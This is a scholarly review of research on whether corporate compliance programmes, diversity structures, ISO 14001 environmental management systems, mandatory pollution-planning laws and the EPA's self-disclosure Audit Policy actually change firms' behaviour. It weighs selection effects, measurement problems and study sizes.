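Suppose the furniture factory hires a safety officer only because the law requires one. The managers expect her just to keep the log tidy. But she has trained for this work, she knows safety officers at other firms, and an explosion would damage her reputation. She learns about the pit from the sprayers. When the managers refuse to move the meter, she points out that they signed a plan to control vapour wherever it collects. They can still refuse, but there is now a written record that they knew about the pit.

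The theory behind such stories comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick, who argued that people come to value an organisation's structures for their own sake. A compliance office gives some employees a career and a professional identity tied to the law's goal, and gives others a place to take their complaints. On this view, a firm that sets up an office for show may create a constituency it can't easily control.

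In *The Open Corporation*, Parker (2002) studied the conditions under which firms regulate themselves effectively. She describes a progression in which managers first commit to responding to a problem, often under outside pressure, then acquire specialist skills, and finally build that goal into ordinary work. A firm can stall at any point. In the chapter "Model Corporate Citizens", Parker discusses a dilemma described by a British compliance manager. Compliance staff have to work closely enough with the business to anticipate its needs, but this can make it hard for them to stand up to the business.

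Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), which he and Ayres later reworked as a chapter of their book, had suggested a way to strengthen their position. Each company would write its own rules for the government to approve and set up an internal group to inspect for violations. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the regulator. In the furniture factory, the safety officer's objection would then reach a regulator who could fine the firm.

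But the staff may become attached to the office rather than its purpose. A training manager's budget depends on the firm continuing to buy training, whether or not it changes what anyone does. Staff who want promotion may also learn to avoid mentioning certain hazards.

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would have to follow the same firms for years. If staff gradually make a token compliance structure effective, conduct should improve as they gain experience and authority, not just when the firm adopts the structure. Internal records should show that staff sometimes persuaded the firm to take costly steps, such as stopping a production line or delaying a product, and kept their jobs afterwards. Staff should also drop routines that turn out to be useless, even if that shrinks their own department.

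Selection effects would complicate such a study. Owners who already care about safety are more likely to give a safety officer real power, and an accident might prompt a firm both to hire one and to change its equipment. The best evidence would come from comparing firms that had to create the office on a date they didn't choose with similar firms that didn't have to create one. The food-safety figures can't settle the question, because they cover whole industries and don't show what happened inside any plant.

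### Whether an imperfect plan is better than none

Firms can copy the outward signs of a good plan as easily as those of a good compliance programme. Defenders of required planning reply that the alternative may be worse. Meat inspectors, for example, would not have found more microbes by sniffing more carcasses. Coglianese and Lazer argue that required planning "may not need to be perfect" where other kinds of rule are hard to apply. Coglianese and Crum make the same argument about AI systems whose harms are hidden or hard to define, for which they think required management may often be "the only practical option".

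Firms often break ordinary rules too. *Building Better Compliance* describes an EPA exercise in which inspectors visited several hundred randomly selected facilities for each of three rules. Violation rates ranged from about 35% for a hazardous waste rule to just over 60% for a water pollution rule. A planning rule that many firms evade may therefore be no worse than the rule it replaces.

Defenders could add that much of the damage Krawiec predicts comes from lowering penalties for firms that have a plan. If every firm has to plan and none gets a lower fine for it, a hollow plan wastes money but doesn't lower the penalty for causing harm. This argument holds only if courts and agencies don't later treat the plan as proof of reasonable care, since that would also lower the penalty.

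The reply is weaker when the plan displaces other safeguards. Suppose all firms are equally dangerous, and a fifth of them take planning seriously and halve their risk. Total risk falls by 10%. If the other four-fifths become 12.5% more dangerous because inspectors spend their time reading plans, the gain disappears. I know of no real-world basis for either number, but the margin is small enough that the claim "better than nothing" needs evidence.

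Regulators sometimes have an alternative to requiring plans. Coglianese describes a study of firms' environmental performance in which the largest improvements, cuts of 80% to 90% in some discharges, came in response to regulation rather than pressure from communities and activists. Where a regulator can measure discharges, limiting them may work better than requiring a plan. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, accept that management-based strategies are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that fear of sanctions may be one of the main reasons firms use environmental management systems well, and recommends these systems as a complement to traditional regulation.

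The defenders' reply has more force where regulators cannot measure results, but it is also harder to test there. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that conditions that prevent a government from setting a good technical standard may also prevent it from recognising good management.

### Where the two views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether compliance structures change results at all. It is narrower than it looks, because even Coglianese says existing research on compliance management systems shows at most a small positive effect on compliance. A small average effect could mean that most structures do a little good, or that a few do a lot while the rest do nothing. Coglianese wants researchers to collect data on what regulators do, how firms respond, and whether the harm then falls, because evidence on only one of these can't show that a rule works.

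The two sides also disagree about enforcement. Coglianese and Crum expect firms to "go through the motions" unless someone audits them, so they would expect larger effects where inspection is closer. Krawiec would expect closer inspection to produce more structures and little else if inspectors look only at those. Comparing firms with similar plans but different kinds of scrutiny would help decide between the two views.

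Finally, they differ on whether an outsider can tell a real structure from a copied one. Escalating penalties and rewards for good planning both depend on making that distinction. If a regulator can tell the difference only by measuring the harm, it could have regulated the harm directly and left the planning to the firm. The defenders therefore need signs of a real structure that an inspector can observe in a firm's daily work at a reasonable cost, and that the firm can't easily fake.

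## Whether corporate compliance programmes reduce violations

When Krawiec wrote in 2003, more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies had an ethics code, but few researchers had checked whether codes changed what employees did. Krawiec reviewed the existing studies and found too little evidence to justify rewarding firms for codes, training or fuller compliance programmes. Later research is somewhat more favourable, at least to certain structures.

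Early studies of ethics codes reached conflicting results and shared many faults. Some researchers asked employees whether they believed codes mattered. Others gave people a hypothetical dilemma in a laboratory, or relied on what respondents said about their own conduct. Krawiec uses these faults to discount the studies that favoured codes, but she concedes that many of the studies that found no effect had them too.

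Mark Schwartz (2001), in *The Nature of the Relationship Between Corporate Codes of Ethics and Behavior*, looked for particular occasions on which a code had changed someone's behaviour. He interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies individually, for an average of 65 minutes. They had worked at their companies for an average of 13.4 years. Most said the code had not changed their behaviour and couldn't give specific examples of it doing so. Some had never consulted it. Krawiec reports that Schwartz concluded codes may be able to change conduct but do so only "on very rare occasions".

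Employees don't always report their motives accurately, though. An employee who turns down a supplier's gift may have forgotten that she learned the rule from the code, and one who took the gift is unlikely to tell an interviewer. A code might also work by giving the company grounds to dismiss someone. The interviews are good evidence that employees seldom use a code as a guide, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

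### Programmes and enforcement records

Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of programme the sentencing guidelines recommend. None of them found that it reduced lawbreaking.

The earliest of these studies, M. Cash Mathews's *Codes of Ethics* (1987), examined 485 corporations and the civil and administrative actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980. Codes and the means of enforcing them had little relationship to violations. Some provisions, such as requiring employees to sign affidavits of compliance or mentioning the company's reputation, were associated with more violations. Mathews suggested that executives at law-abiding firms may feel less need to convince others of their good reputation. These codes predate the 1991 guidelines, so the firms can't have written them to earn the sentencing discount.

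Marie McKendall and a co-author published the second study in 1997. The third, *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002), by McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers, compared firms' compliance structures over time with their violations of US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules. The researchers measured every element in the guidelines except the appointment of a particular person to run the programme. The structures had no effect on violations overall.

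McKendall and her colleagues did find that firms with more of these structures had more wilful and repeat violations. A wilful violation is one the employer commits knowingly, and a repeat violation is one for which OSHA has cited the employer before. Managers are more likely to know about these violations than about others. They therefore speculated that firms may use compliance programmes to hide managers' involvement or to reduce the firm's liability for deliberate lawbreaking.

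Their explanation fits Krawiec's theory, but there are other explanations. Suppose an internal audit tells a manager that a machine lacks a guard, and the manager does nothing. An OSHA inspector who finds the audit report can show that the employer knew. At a firm with no audits, the same missing guard might count as an ordinary violation. The audit would have raised the number of violations classed as wilful without changing the total, which is the pattern McKendall and her colleagues found. It would still have failed to protect the worker, but the firm would not have used it to hide anything.

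OSHA's count of repeat violations is also a poor measure of how often firms break the same rule twice. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues identified serious violations of 91 frequently cited standards at manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2002, then followed later inspections of the same plants over ten years. OSHA formally recorded few repeat violations, but inspectors found new violations of the same standards considerably more often. Differences between firms in the official count may partly reflect how OSHA classifies violations.

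### Small effects are easy to miss

A study that finds no effect may be too small to detect one. Suppose a programme prevents one violation in ten, and an agency records an average of two violations at each firm without a programme. A hundred such firms would have about 200 violations, and a hundred similar firms with the programme about 180. Chance commonly shifts the difference between the two groups by about 20, so a study of this size would find a statistically significant effect only about one time in six.

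The early studies are therefore compatible with Coglianese and Nash's review, *Compliance Management Systems*, which finds that firms with certain types of system have fewer violations and manage risk better, but that the effects appear "rather modest". They add that a large organisation generally needs more than a checklist, including suitable attitudes among managers, a supportive culture and good information technology.

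The evidence is less encouraging for compliance measures that the government imposes on a firm it has caught. Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, studied nearly 275 companies prosecuted between 2001 and 2018. According to *Building Better Compliance*, they found no correlation between requiring a company to undergo audits or accept an outside monitor and whether prosecutors charged it again. But prosecutors may reserve monitors for the worst offenders, in which case a monitor that brought a bad company up to the average would appear to have had no effect.

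Much of this research covers large companies, so its results may not apply to every organisation that needs a programme. Martinez (2026) points out in *Purpose Driven Compliance* that a small brokerage firm and a private university have compliance obligations, just as a multinational does.

### Which structures changed who became a manager

Employment offers a better test because some of the results are easier to count, but Krawiec had little evidence from this field. In 1998, 75% of Fortune 500 firms had diversity training. When Katerina Bezrukova and Karen Jehn reviewed twenty studies of this training in 2001, they found it too soon to draw comprehensive conclusions. Many of the studies reported that participants became more aware of diversity issues, but few showed changes in their attitudes or behaviour.

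Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Their data came from the reports that medium and large employers file each year on the race and sex of their workers in nine broad job categories, and from a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven programmes. They compared each workplace before and after adoption, adjusting for national trends and for changes in such things as its size and the pool of workers it could promote. A programme would therefore not look effective just because workplaces that had always been keen to promote women adopted it.

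Three of the programmes make someone responsible for results: affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff. Under an affirmative action plan, the employer compares its workforce with the available labour each year and sets goals, usually with a named official in charge. On a diversity committee, people from several departments propose remedies and monitor progress. The other programmes try to reduce managers' bias, through training and feedback, or to reduce the isolation of women and minority workers, through networking and mentoring.

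The table shows the average change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. These odds are the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
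| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

Of the programmes, only committees and full-time staff helped all three groups. Some of these percentage changes look large because they start from a low base. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to an estimated 1.8%. For white women it rose from 23.0% to 26.2%.

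The training result looks like a means-ends gap. Among workplaces that trained their managers, 70% made the course compulsory, and 98% of the courses had a live instructor. The firms did what they said they would, but the share of managers from the three groups didn't rise.

Training had a more favourable effect on white women's share of management in workplaces where a plan, a committee or diversity staff made someone responsible for the results. Kalev and colleagues tested whether this support changed the effects of four programmes, including training, on each of four groups, including white men. Six of the sixteen results were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one. All six favoured women or black men, or reduced white men's share, but no programme helped every group even with this support.

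The number of programmes a workplace had was a poor guide to their effect. White women's share of management rose with each additional programme, but black men did no better in workplaces with three or more programmes than in workplaces with none. An inspector who counted programmes would therefore have given the highest marks to firms that had made no measurable difference for black men.

The study also found that becoming a federal contractor, which required writing an affirmative action plan, did not by itself increase the share of managers who were women or black. When federal officials reviewed a contractor's compliance, as they did with 32% of contractors, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8% for both white women and black men. Discrimination lawsuits preceded gains for white women, black women and black men. Training was followed by gains for white women and black men among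 contractors, but by losses for white and black women among other employers. This supports the view that outside scrutiny makes a structure more useful, although contractors also tend to put someone in charge of compliance, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Kalev and colleagues checked whether firms were already changing two or three years before they adopted a programme, and repeated the analysis using only firms that adopted it at some point. Neither check altered the main results much. The researchers could not rule out that something else changing at the same time explained the results, such as a new chief executive who sets up a committee and promotes more women in the same year.

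The study counts managers rather than violations, which is a larger limitation for anyone interested in lawbreaking. A firm can promote more women and still underpay them, or have few black managers without having broken the law. The study also groups together all managers above first-line supervisors, so its figures can't show whether anyone reached the top.

### Why counts of violations mislead

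If mostly careful firms adopt a compliance programme, selection effects can make it look more effective than it is. Four university studies found slightly better attitudes among students who had taken diversity training, but Bezrukova and Jehn attributed the difference to which students had chosen to take part.

Selection can also make a programme look worse, because trouble leads firms to adopt one. Australia's competition regulator, for example, has sometimes forced firms to set up programmes. A researcher who compared the scandal-hit defence contractors of the 1980s with other companies might have concluded that ethics officers were associated with fraud. Adjusting for size and industry doesn't remove either bias, because the researcher usually can't measure how careful a firm was, or how much trouble it was in, before it adopted the programme.

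Agencies and researchers see only the violations that are detected, and a good programme may increase the share that are. Imagine three firms that would each commit 100 violations a year without a programme. The first has no programme. The second has one that prevents 30 violations and encourages employees to report the rest. The third has one that prevents none and teaches employees to keep quiet.

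| Firm | Actual violations | Share that comes to light | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Prevents and reveals violations | 70 | 40% | 28 |
| Conceals violations | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The second firm has reduced its violations by 30%, but its record is 40% worse than that of the firm with no programme. Its record would improve only if the share of its violations that comes to light stayed below about 29%. The third firm appears to have halved its violations.

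A regulator can get around this by looking for violations itself. If inspectors arrived unannounced at all three firms and found half of the violations at each, they would record 50, 35 and 50, correctly showing 30% fewer at the second firm. This works only if the programme does not affect the share of violations that inspectors find. The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij and the criminologist Melissa Rorie warn in *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that a business may tidy up for an inspection, so that the inspector sees an unusual day.

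Even a surprise inspection can miss some violations. An inspector can see that a machine has no guard, but customers overcharged under a price-fixing agreement may never learn that anyone broke the law. Firms are also unlikely to report their most serious offences, since doing so could make them liable. Many instead record the number of training sessions they held or the amount they spent on safety equipment, which measure the programme rather than misconduct. Soltes notes that managers, like prosecutors, struggle to judge what a firm's compliance spending achieves.

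Surveys have a similar weakness. For *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, Parker and Nielsen asked 999 of Australia's largest businesses how far they had implemented programmes for obeying competition and consumer law. Such a survey can reveal policy-practice gaps if firms answer honestly, but a firm with a complete programme may still have a means-ends gap. In *The Challenge of Empirical Research on Business Compliance in Regulatory Capitalism*, Parker and Nielsen (2009) argue that compliance itself is hard to define and measure because so many public and private bodies now try to regulate business. Two researchers can disagree about whether the same firm complies if one checks the letter of a rule and the other its purpose.

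### What the more effective programmes had in common

In the diversity study, the most reliable structures made a person or group responsible for improving a result and checking progress towards it. Codes and training give everyone a duty without putting anyone in charge. Kalev and colleagues explain the difference with Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling. They argue that managers who also have production quotas and financial targets tend to neglect a goal everyone shares.

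This finding complicates the bleak result from OSHA's records. McKendall and her colleagues measured every element of the sentencing guidelines except whether a specific person was in charge, which is close to what worked best for diversity. Their study may have missed the feature that separates useful programmes from useless ones. The study can't show this, and an official who has the title but no authority could be as cosmetic as a written code.

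The evidence for the second feature, outside scrutiny, is less consistent. Most of it comes from the gains that followed federal reviews and lawsuits, and Lund and Sarin's results for monitors conflict with it. The evidence on managers' attitudes and the firm's culture is harder to interpret. Coglianese and Nash consider both necessary, but a firm whose managers care about the law might have few violations even without a programme.

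None of this evidence is strong enough to turn into a checklist. The case for putting someone in charge depends heavily on one study of one field of law in one country. In that setting, the person in charge could also count the results every year, which isn't possible with rare explosions.

### A study that could settle it

A regulator that has to introduce mandatory compliance programmes across an industry in stages could test whether they reduce violations if it drew lots to decide which firms went first. Careful and troubled firms would then be about equally common in the early and later groups, which would remove the selection effect. Inspectors would visit firms in both groups without warning, not knowing which group each firm was in, and look for the same violations, whether or not the firm had reported them.

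The regulator could also randomly split the first group in half. One half would adopt a code and training, and the other would add an official with authority to stop work. The second half should have fewer violations if Kalev and colleagues' result carries over to safety. If Krawiec is right, neither half should do much better than the firms still waiting.

Such a trial would need about 750 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect of a programme that prevents one in ten violations, assuming an average of two recorded violations per firm. It would also have to run for several years because, under the theory that staff gradually turn a token structure into a real one, little would change at first.

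Inspections alone would not show why a programme succeeded or failed. Van Rooij and Rorie recommend combining figures with interviews and long observation inside firms, where researchers can see conduct that never reaches an official report. Few companies allow this, partly because they fear the findings will create liability. Van Rooij and Rorie suggest that regulators reassure firms that measuring misconduct properly will not hurt them.

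Even with full access, the trial would work only for violations that happen often enough to measure. Explosions are too rare, so researchers would have to count earlier problems, such as blocked vents or ignored alarms, and they would need separate evidence that reducing these makes an explosion less likely.

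## Whether environmental management systems reduce pollution

Pollution is easier to measure than lawbreaking. An inspector can measure what a paper mill discharges, and in many countries the mill has to report the amount whether or not it has broken a rule. Environmental management systems are therefore a better test than corporate compliance programmes of whether internal procedures change anything outside the firm. There are also many of them to study. About 448,000 sites in 181 countries had an ISO 14001 certificate in 2018, according to *The impact of ISO 14001 on firm environmental and economic performance* (Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi, 2021).

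### What the certificate requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, launched ISO 14001, its standard for environmental management systems, in 1996. Iatridis and Kesidou (2016), in *What drives substantive versus symbolic implementation of ISO14001*, describe it as a repeating cycle of four steps. A firm first lists the parts of its work that affect the environment, such as energy, water and waste, and sets objectives and targets for them. It then builds these into daily work by training staff, assigning duties and keeping records. Third, it measures its progress through internal audits and management reviews. Finally, it corrects any departures from the standard and tries to prevent new ones.

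The firm pays an outside auditor, who checks the system before certifying it and returns every year. According to Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, setting up a system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and a US official put the cost for large facilities at about $1 million.

ISO 14001 sets no limit on pollution. As Yin and Schmeidler (2008) explain in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, it doesn't require a firm to publish its emissions or to do more than comply with the law. One furniture factory might aim to halve its solvent emissions within three years, while another aims to cut them by 2%. Both can hold the same certificate if they train their staff, keep their records and follow up missed targets.

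The 2015 revision of ISO 14001 put more emphasis on improving environmental performance, but firms still choose their own targets. Ferrón-Vílchez (2016), in *Does Symbolism Benefit Environmental and Business Performance*, cites researchers who find the audits lax because auditors don't really assess whether the procedures have become part of the firm's work.

### Studies that found less pollution

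The best-known favourable study covers more than 3,000 US facilities that count as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak swords" are the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions, which make the result more surprising. The result held after they adjusted for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and for the possibility that facilities already likely to improve were also more likely to seek certification.

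In *Green Clubs*, a study of about 3,700 facilities, the same researchers found that certification reduced the time facilities spent in breach of government rules. They suggest that the system helps firms that break rules out of ignorance and that the outside audit deters firms that break them on purpose, but they had no direct evidence for either explanation.

Prakash and Potoski think firms accept the cost of certification because the certificate improves their reputation. A manager at one certified facility reported flying an ISO 14001 flag. The managers they interviewed at three certified plants all said the paperwork was a substantial burden. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they again conclude that certified facilities pollute less and comply better on average. These works are closely related and come from the same two researchers, so they are weaker evidence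 than three independent findings would be.

Arocena and his co-authors followed 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018 and recorded what share of each company's sites held a certificate, which averaged about a third. Companies with a larger share emitted less carbon dioxide per unit of revenue. The difference was greater for companies based in countries with weaker environmental performance, perhaps because firms elsewhere had already made the easier improvements.

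Revenue is an imperfect basis for measuring carbon intensity, since a company can lower its intensity by raising prices without burning less fuel. Arocena and colleagues also acknowledge that listed companies get more public scrutiny than most, so these companies may take the standard more seriously.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Ann Terlaak (2005) distinguished between having an environmental management system and having it certified. According to Yin and Schmeidler's summary of the study, certification added little to what a firm gained from having a system. King and his co-authors saw the certificate mainly as a signal to outsiders who can't observe a firm's environmental practices.

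Philippe Barla's 2007 study of Quebec's pulp and paper industry used monthly discharge records from 37 mills between 1997 and 2003. After certification, mills did not release fewer suspended solids or less process water. The results were mixed for biological oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decays in a river.

*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016) compared 66 certified Swedish manufacturers with 50 uncertified ones over 12 years. The study accounted for improvements firms had made before adopting the standard, which reduces the selection effect. The change in the rate of improvement showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any of six environmental areas. There were hints that certified firms did better on energy and waste, and uncertified firms on air emissions.

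### Why the studies disagree

Studies differ in which uncertified firms they compare with certified ones. Suppose a furniture factory sets up a management system, cuts its emissions, and gets a certificate two years later to please a foreign buyer. It will look cleaner than a factory with no system, but it may look no different from one that has the same system and never applied for the certificate. Potoski and Prakash's result and King's could therefore both be right. The choice of comparison can't explain all the disagreement, though, because Yin and Schmeidler found studies on both sides within each type of comparison.

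The studies also measured different outcomes. Potoski and Prakash looked at air emissions, Barla at discharges into water, and Arocena at carbon. A firm chooses which of its environmental effects to work on, so a system that reduces waste may not reduce air emissions.

Sample size matters too, especially if only some certified firms improve. Suppose 40% of them use their system seriously and reduce pollution by 20 percentage points more than they otherwise would have, while the rest change nothing. The average effect is then 8 points. If other changes in firms' pollution have a standard deviation of 30 points, a study the size of the Swedish one would find a significant difference only about three times in ten. A study of 3,000 facilities would find one about nine times in ten, even if only 150 of them were certified.

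The Swedish result is therefore weak evidence that certification does nothing, and Potoski and Prakash's result is weak evidence that a typical certified plant has become cleaner. Researchers had to look at what firms did after certification to find out whether a minority of them accounted for the improvement.

### Inside certified firms

Olivier Boiral (2007) studied certified organisations in Canada and found four ways of adopting the standard, which he called ritual, decoupled, mobilised and proactive. In the ritual and decoupled cases, few people took part and nobody seriously questioned existing practices. In the mobilised and proactive cases, employees and production managers applied the standard and changed how they worked. Ritual adoption was associated with strong outside pressure.

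Boiral later interviewed 189 managers and other employees about ISO 14001 and the related quality standard, ISO 9001. Their complaints included excessive bureaucracy, patchy follow-up of improvements and audits that lacked rigour. Iatridis and Kesidou describe how firms get through an audit without using the system. They try to produce the evidence just before the auditor's annual visit.

Their own research took place in Greece, where the number of certificates more than doubled between 2009 and 2013, during a severe economic crisis. They interviewed people at 45 certified firms. Some firms found that a symbolic system was enough to protect their standing at home, where outside pressure was weak. Others put the standard into practice because they wanted to sell abroad or cut costs. A regulator could not have told these firms apart from their certificates alone.

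To measure how common each approach was, Yin and Schmeidler surveyed American certificate holders in 2005 and 2006, asking how far they had built the standard into daily operations, on a scale from 1 to 5. About 40% gave answers averaging 4 or more, meaning to a large extent, while almost 11% reported making little or no effort. The true share of firms making little or no effort may well be higher, because the respondents were environmental managers, who had reason to speak well of their own systems, and only about one in eight of the firms contacted replied.

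Facilities that used the standard in their daily work reported more improvement, as did those that set clear performance goals and regularly measured progress towards them, which the standard doesn't require. On Yin and Schmeidler's estimates, a facility that scored 4 on both practices would rate its improvement about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than a facility that scored 2 on both. That is a large difference, but the same managers rated both the practices and the improvement, and an enthusiastic manager may have given high marks to everything.

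Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) compared certified firms with uncertified ones. Ferrón Vílchez (2016), in *The dark side of ISO 14001*, reports their main finding that firms that had spent little time or money maintaining their systems had environmental results statistically no different from those of firms that had never adopted the standard.

### Firms that measure and firms that don't

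Ferrón-Vílchez found a similar split in a larger sample of 1,214 manufacturing firms, using a 2003 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The firms were from Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Norway and the United States. She grouped them by whether they held a certificate and whether they regularly monitored at least three of five environmental effects. Of the certified firms, 177 monitored at least three and 100 did not.

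She then estimated how likely each group was to report having reduced each effect, per unit of output, over the previous three years. The table converts her estimates into percentages by assuming that a firm with no certificate and little monitoring has a 30% chance of reporting a reduction.

| Environmental effect | Certificate, little monitoring | No certificate, wide monitoring | Certificate and wide monitoring |
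|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, water and other resources | 23% | 60% | 78% |
| Solid waste | 45% | 48% | 71% |
| Wastewater | 30% | 63% | 71% |
| Local or regional air pollution | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| Global pollutants, such as greenhouse gases | 55% | 46% | 72% |

None of the figures in the first column differs significantly from 30%, but all those in the other two columns do. Ferrón-Vílchez concludes that only certified firms that monitor widely get the full benefit of the standard. The contrast is clearest for resources and wastewater, where certification without monitoring was associated with no improvement.

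The results for air are less clear. Certified firms that monitored little did about as well on local air pollution as those that monitored widely. The result for the firms that monitored little was not statistically significant, partly because there were only 100 of them, so it does not show that their systems had no effect on air pollution.

Using monitoring to identify serious firms also creates a problem. A manager who doesn't measure wastewater has little basis for reporting that it has fallen and may tick "no change", so part of the gap between the groups could come from differences in what managers know. The article's table of average scores adds to the doubt, because according to its key, the uncertified firms that monitored little had improved the most.

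Selection is harder to deal with. A firm that has already decided to cut its emissions will probably start measuring them. To adjust for this, Ferrón-Vílchez predicted which group each firm would fall into using factors such as pressure from employees, customers and environmental organizations. That works only if these pressures affect pollution solely through the firm's choice of system, but an environmental organization can also persuade a firm to install a filter.

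### A result that points the other way

Ferrón Vílchez's other article, *The dark side of ISO 14001*, uses data on 1,961 facilities from the same survey to argue that symbolic behaviour makes certification more likely. She classed a facility as symbolic if its managers considered corporate image a very important reason for their environmental practices but it had improved in at most two of the five areas. Her estimates imply that symbolic behaviour raises the odds of holding a certificate by 69%.

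By this definition, 154 of the 645 certified facilities (24%) were symbolic, compared with 29% of the uncertified ones. Certification is positively associated with symbolic behaviour only after Ferrón Vílchez adjusts for country, size, the number of areas improved and the importance of image. She built the measure of symbolic behaviour from the last two, so it is hard to say what is left of it after adjusting for them.

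She also reports that symbolic behaviour increases the probability of certification by 62.84%, but that figure comes from converting the odds incorrectly. For a facility with a one-in-three chance of certification, the estimate implies a rise to about 46%.

Her model offers some support for the standard. If two similar facilities have managers who care a great deal about image, the one that has improved in all five areas has about four times the odds of holding a certificate as one that has improved in none. This counts against the idea that certification mainly attracts firms that haven't improved, though it doesn't show that the certificate caused the improvement.

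### When the law requires a plan

Firms choose whether to adopt ISO 14001, so even the best of these studies rests on a guess about what certified firms would have done without it. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) examined mandatory planning. Fourteen US states, including Massachusetts, had adopted laws requiring plants to study their use or release of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it.

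Bennear used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more, by roughly 30%, and were more likely to change their materials or processes so that they produced less waste in the first place. The comparison with plants in other states makes this stronger evidence than the Massachusetts figures alone.

The difference lasted for only about the first six years after a state adopted its law. Firms may have found the cheap improvements early and then run out of them, as one would expect if planning works by making managers look for savings they had overlooked. In that case, the law has worked. Or planning may have become a routine that nobody learned from, in which case closer inspection by regulators might make it useful again.

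When a state requires every plant to plan, firms no longer choose whether to plan, but states still choose whether to pass such a law. A state that passes a planning law may also inspect more often or have more active environmental groups, and either could reduce pollution without the plans. The data are also weak because plants report their own releases, and only for chemicals they handle in more than a certain quantity. A plant that drops just below the threshold disappears from the data, although it may be releasing almost as much as before. Planning laws encourage plants to use less of a chemical, so they could cause more plants to disappear in this way.

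Even so, Bennear's study is the best evidence here that required planning can change what firms do. The plants in her study included many whose managers would never have volunteered for a management system, and they still reduced their releases more than plants elsewhere. A plant that plans to use less of a toxic solvent can check how much it bought, but it is less clear whether required planning would work for harms that firms can't count each year.

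### What a certificate tells a regulator

Some researchers and officials have proposed lighter regulation for certified firms, and some US states have taken steps toward it. The nine regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed all saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment. One in Wisconsin called it the "gold standard" of its kind, but added that few regulators would give certified facilities an automatic pass.

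Ferrón-Vílchez's figures support that caution. About 64% of the certified firms she studied monitored at least three environmental effects, but so did 53% of the uncertified ones. A certificate was therefore weak evidence of whether a firm measured its own pollution. If regulators had inspected certified firms less often, more than a third of those firms would have been monitoring two effects or fewer.

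Frequent inspection may also encourage monitoring. In the same survey, facilities inspected more often were somewhat more likely to monitor widely without holding a certificate. This could also be because inspectors visited dirtier plants more often, and those plants have more to measure. But if inspection does encourage monitoring, a regulator who rewards certificates with fewer visits could weaken the practice that best distinguishes firms that use their systems from those that only display them.

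## What happened when regulators offered leniency for self-policing

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA has offered since 1995 to waive most or all of the punishment for firms that find, report and fix their own violations. The policy is a direct test of negotiated governance because firms take over part of the inspector's job in return for a lower penalty. Researchers can compare what firms report with what inspectors find, and check whether the firms that came forward behaved better afterwards.

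### What a firm must do and what it escapes

Regulators adopted the policy in response to a complaint from industry. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe how the brewer Coors investigated its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. State officials, who would never have known otherwise, sought more than $1 million in fines. Firms that expect such fines may choose not to investigate their own plants.

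The EPA divides a civil penalty into two parts. One recovers what the firm gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by installing a filter three years late. The other, which the EPA calls "gravity-based", is the punishment. Under its revised policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the EPA waives the entire gravity-based part if the firm meets nine conditions.

The firm must have discovered the violation voluntarily, through an audit or a compliance management system. It must report the violation within 21 days, without prompting from the government or someone suing it. It must then correct the violation, take steps to prevent another and cooperate with the agency. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify. A firm that meets every condition except systematic discovery, perhaps because a manager found the problem by chance, still gets 75% off the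 punitive part of the penalty. The EPA will also generally not recommend prosecuting the firm, although it may recommend prosecuting individuals.

The EPA reserves the right to recover a firm's gains because firms could otherwise profit from delay. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a firm that knows the EPA tests its chimney every December. If the agency forgave everything, the firm could switch off its pollution scrubber each January and confess each November.

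The EPA hoped that leniency would lead firms to audit themselves more often and more thoroughly, since it lacked the resources to secure universal compliance alone. It cited a 1995 survey in which more than half of the companies said they would expand their audits in exchange for lower penalties. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88% of the users who answered an EPA survey said they would use the policy again. By 2020, more than 10,000 entities had disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities (EPA, 2021). These figures show that many firms liked the offer, but they provide little evidence about its effect on pollution.

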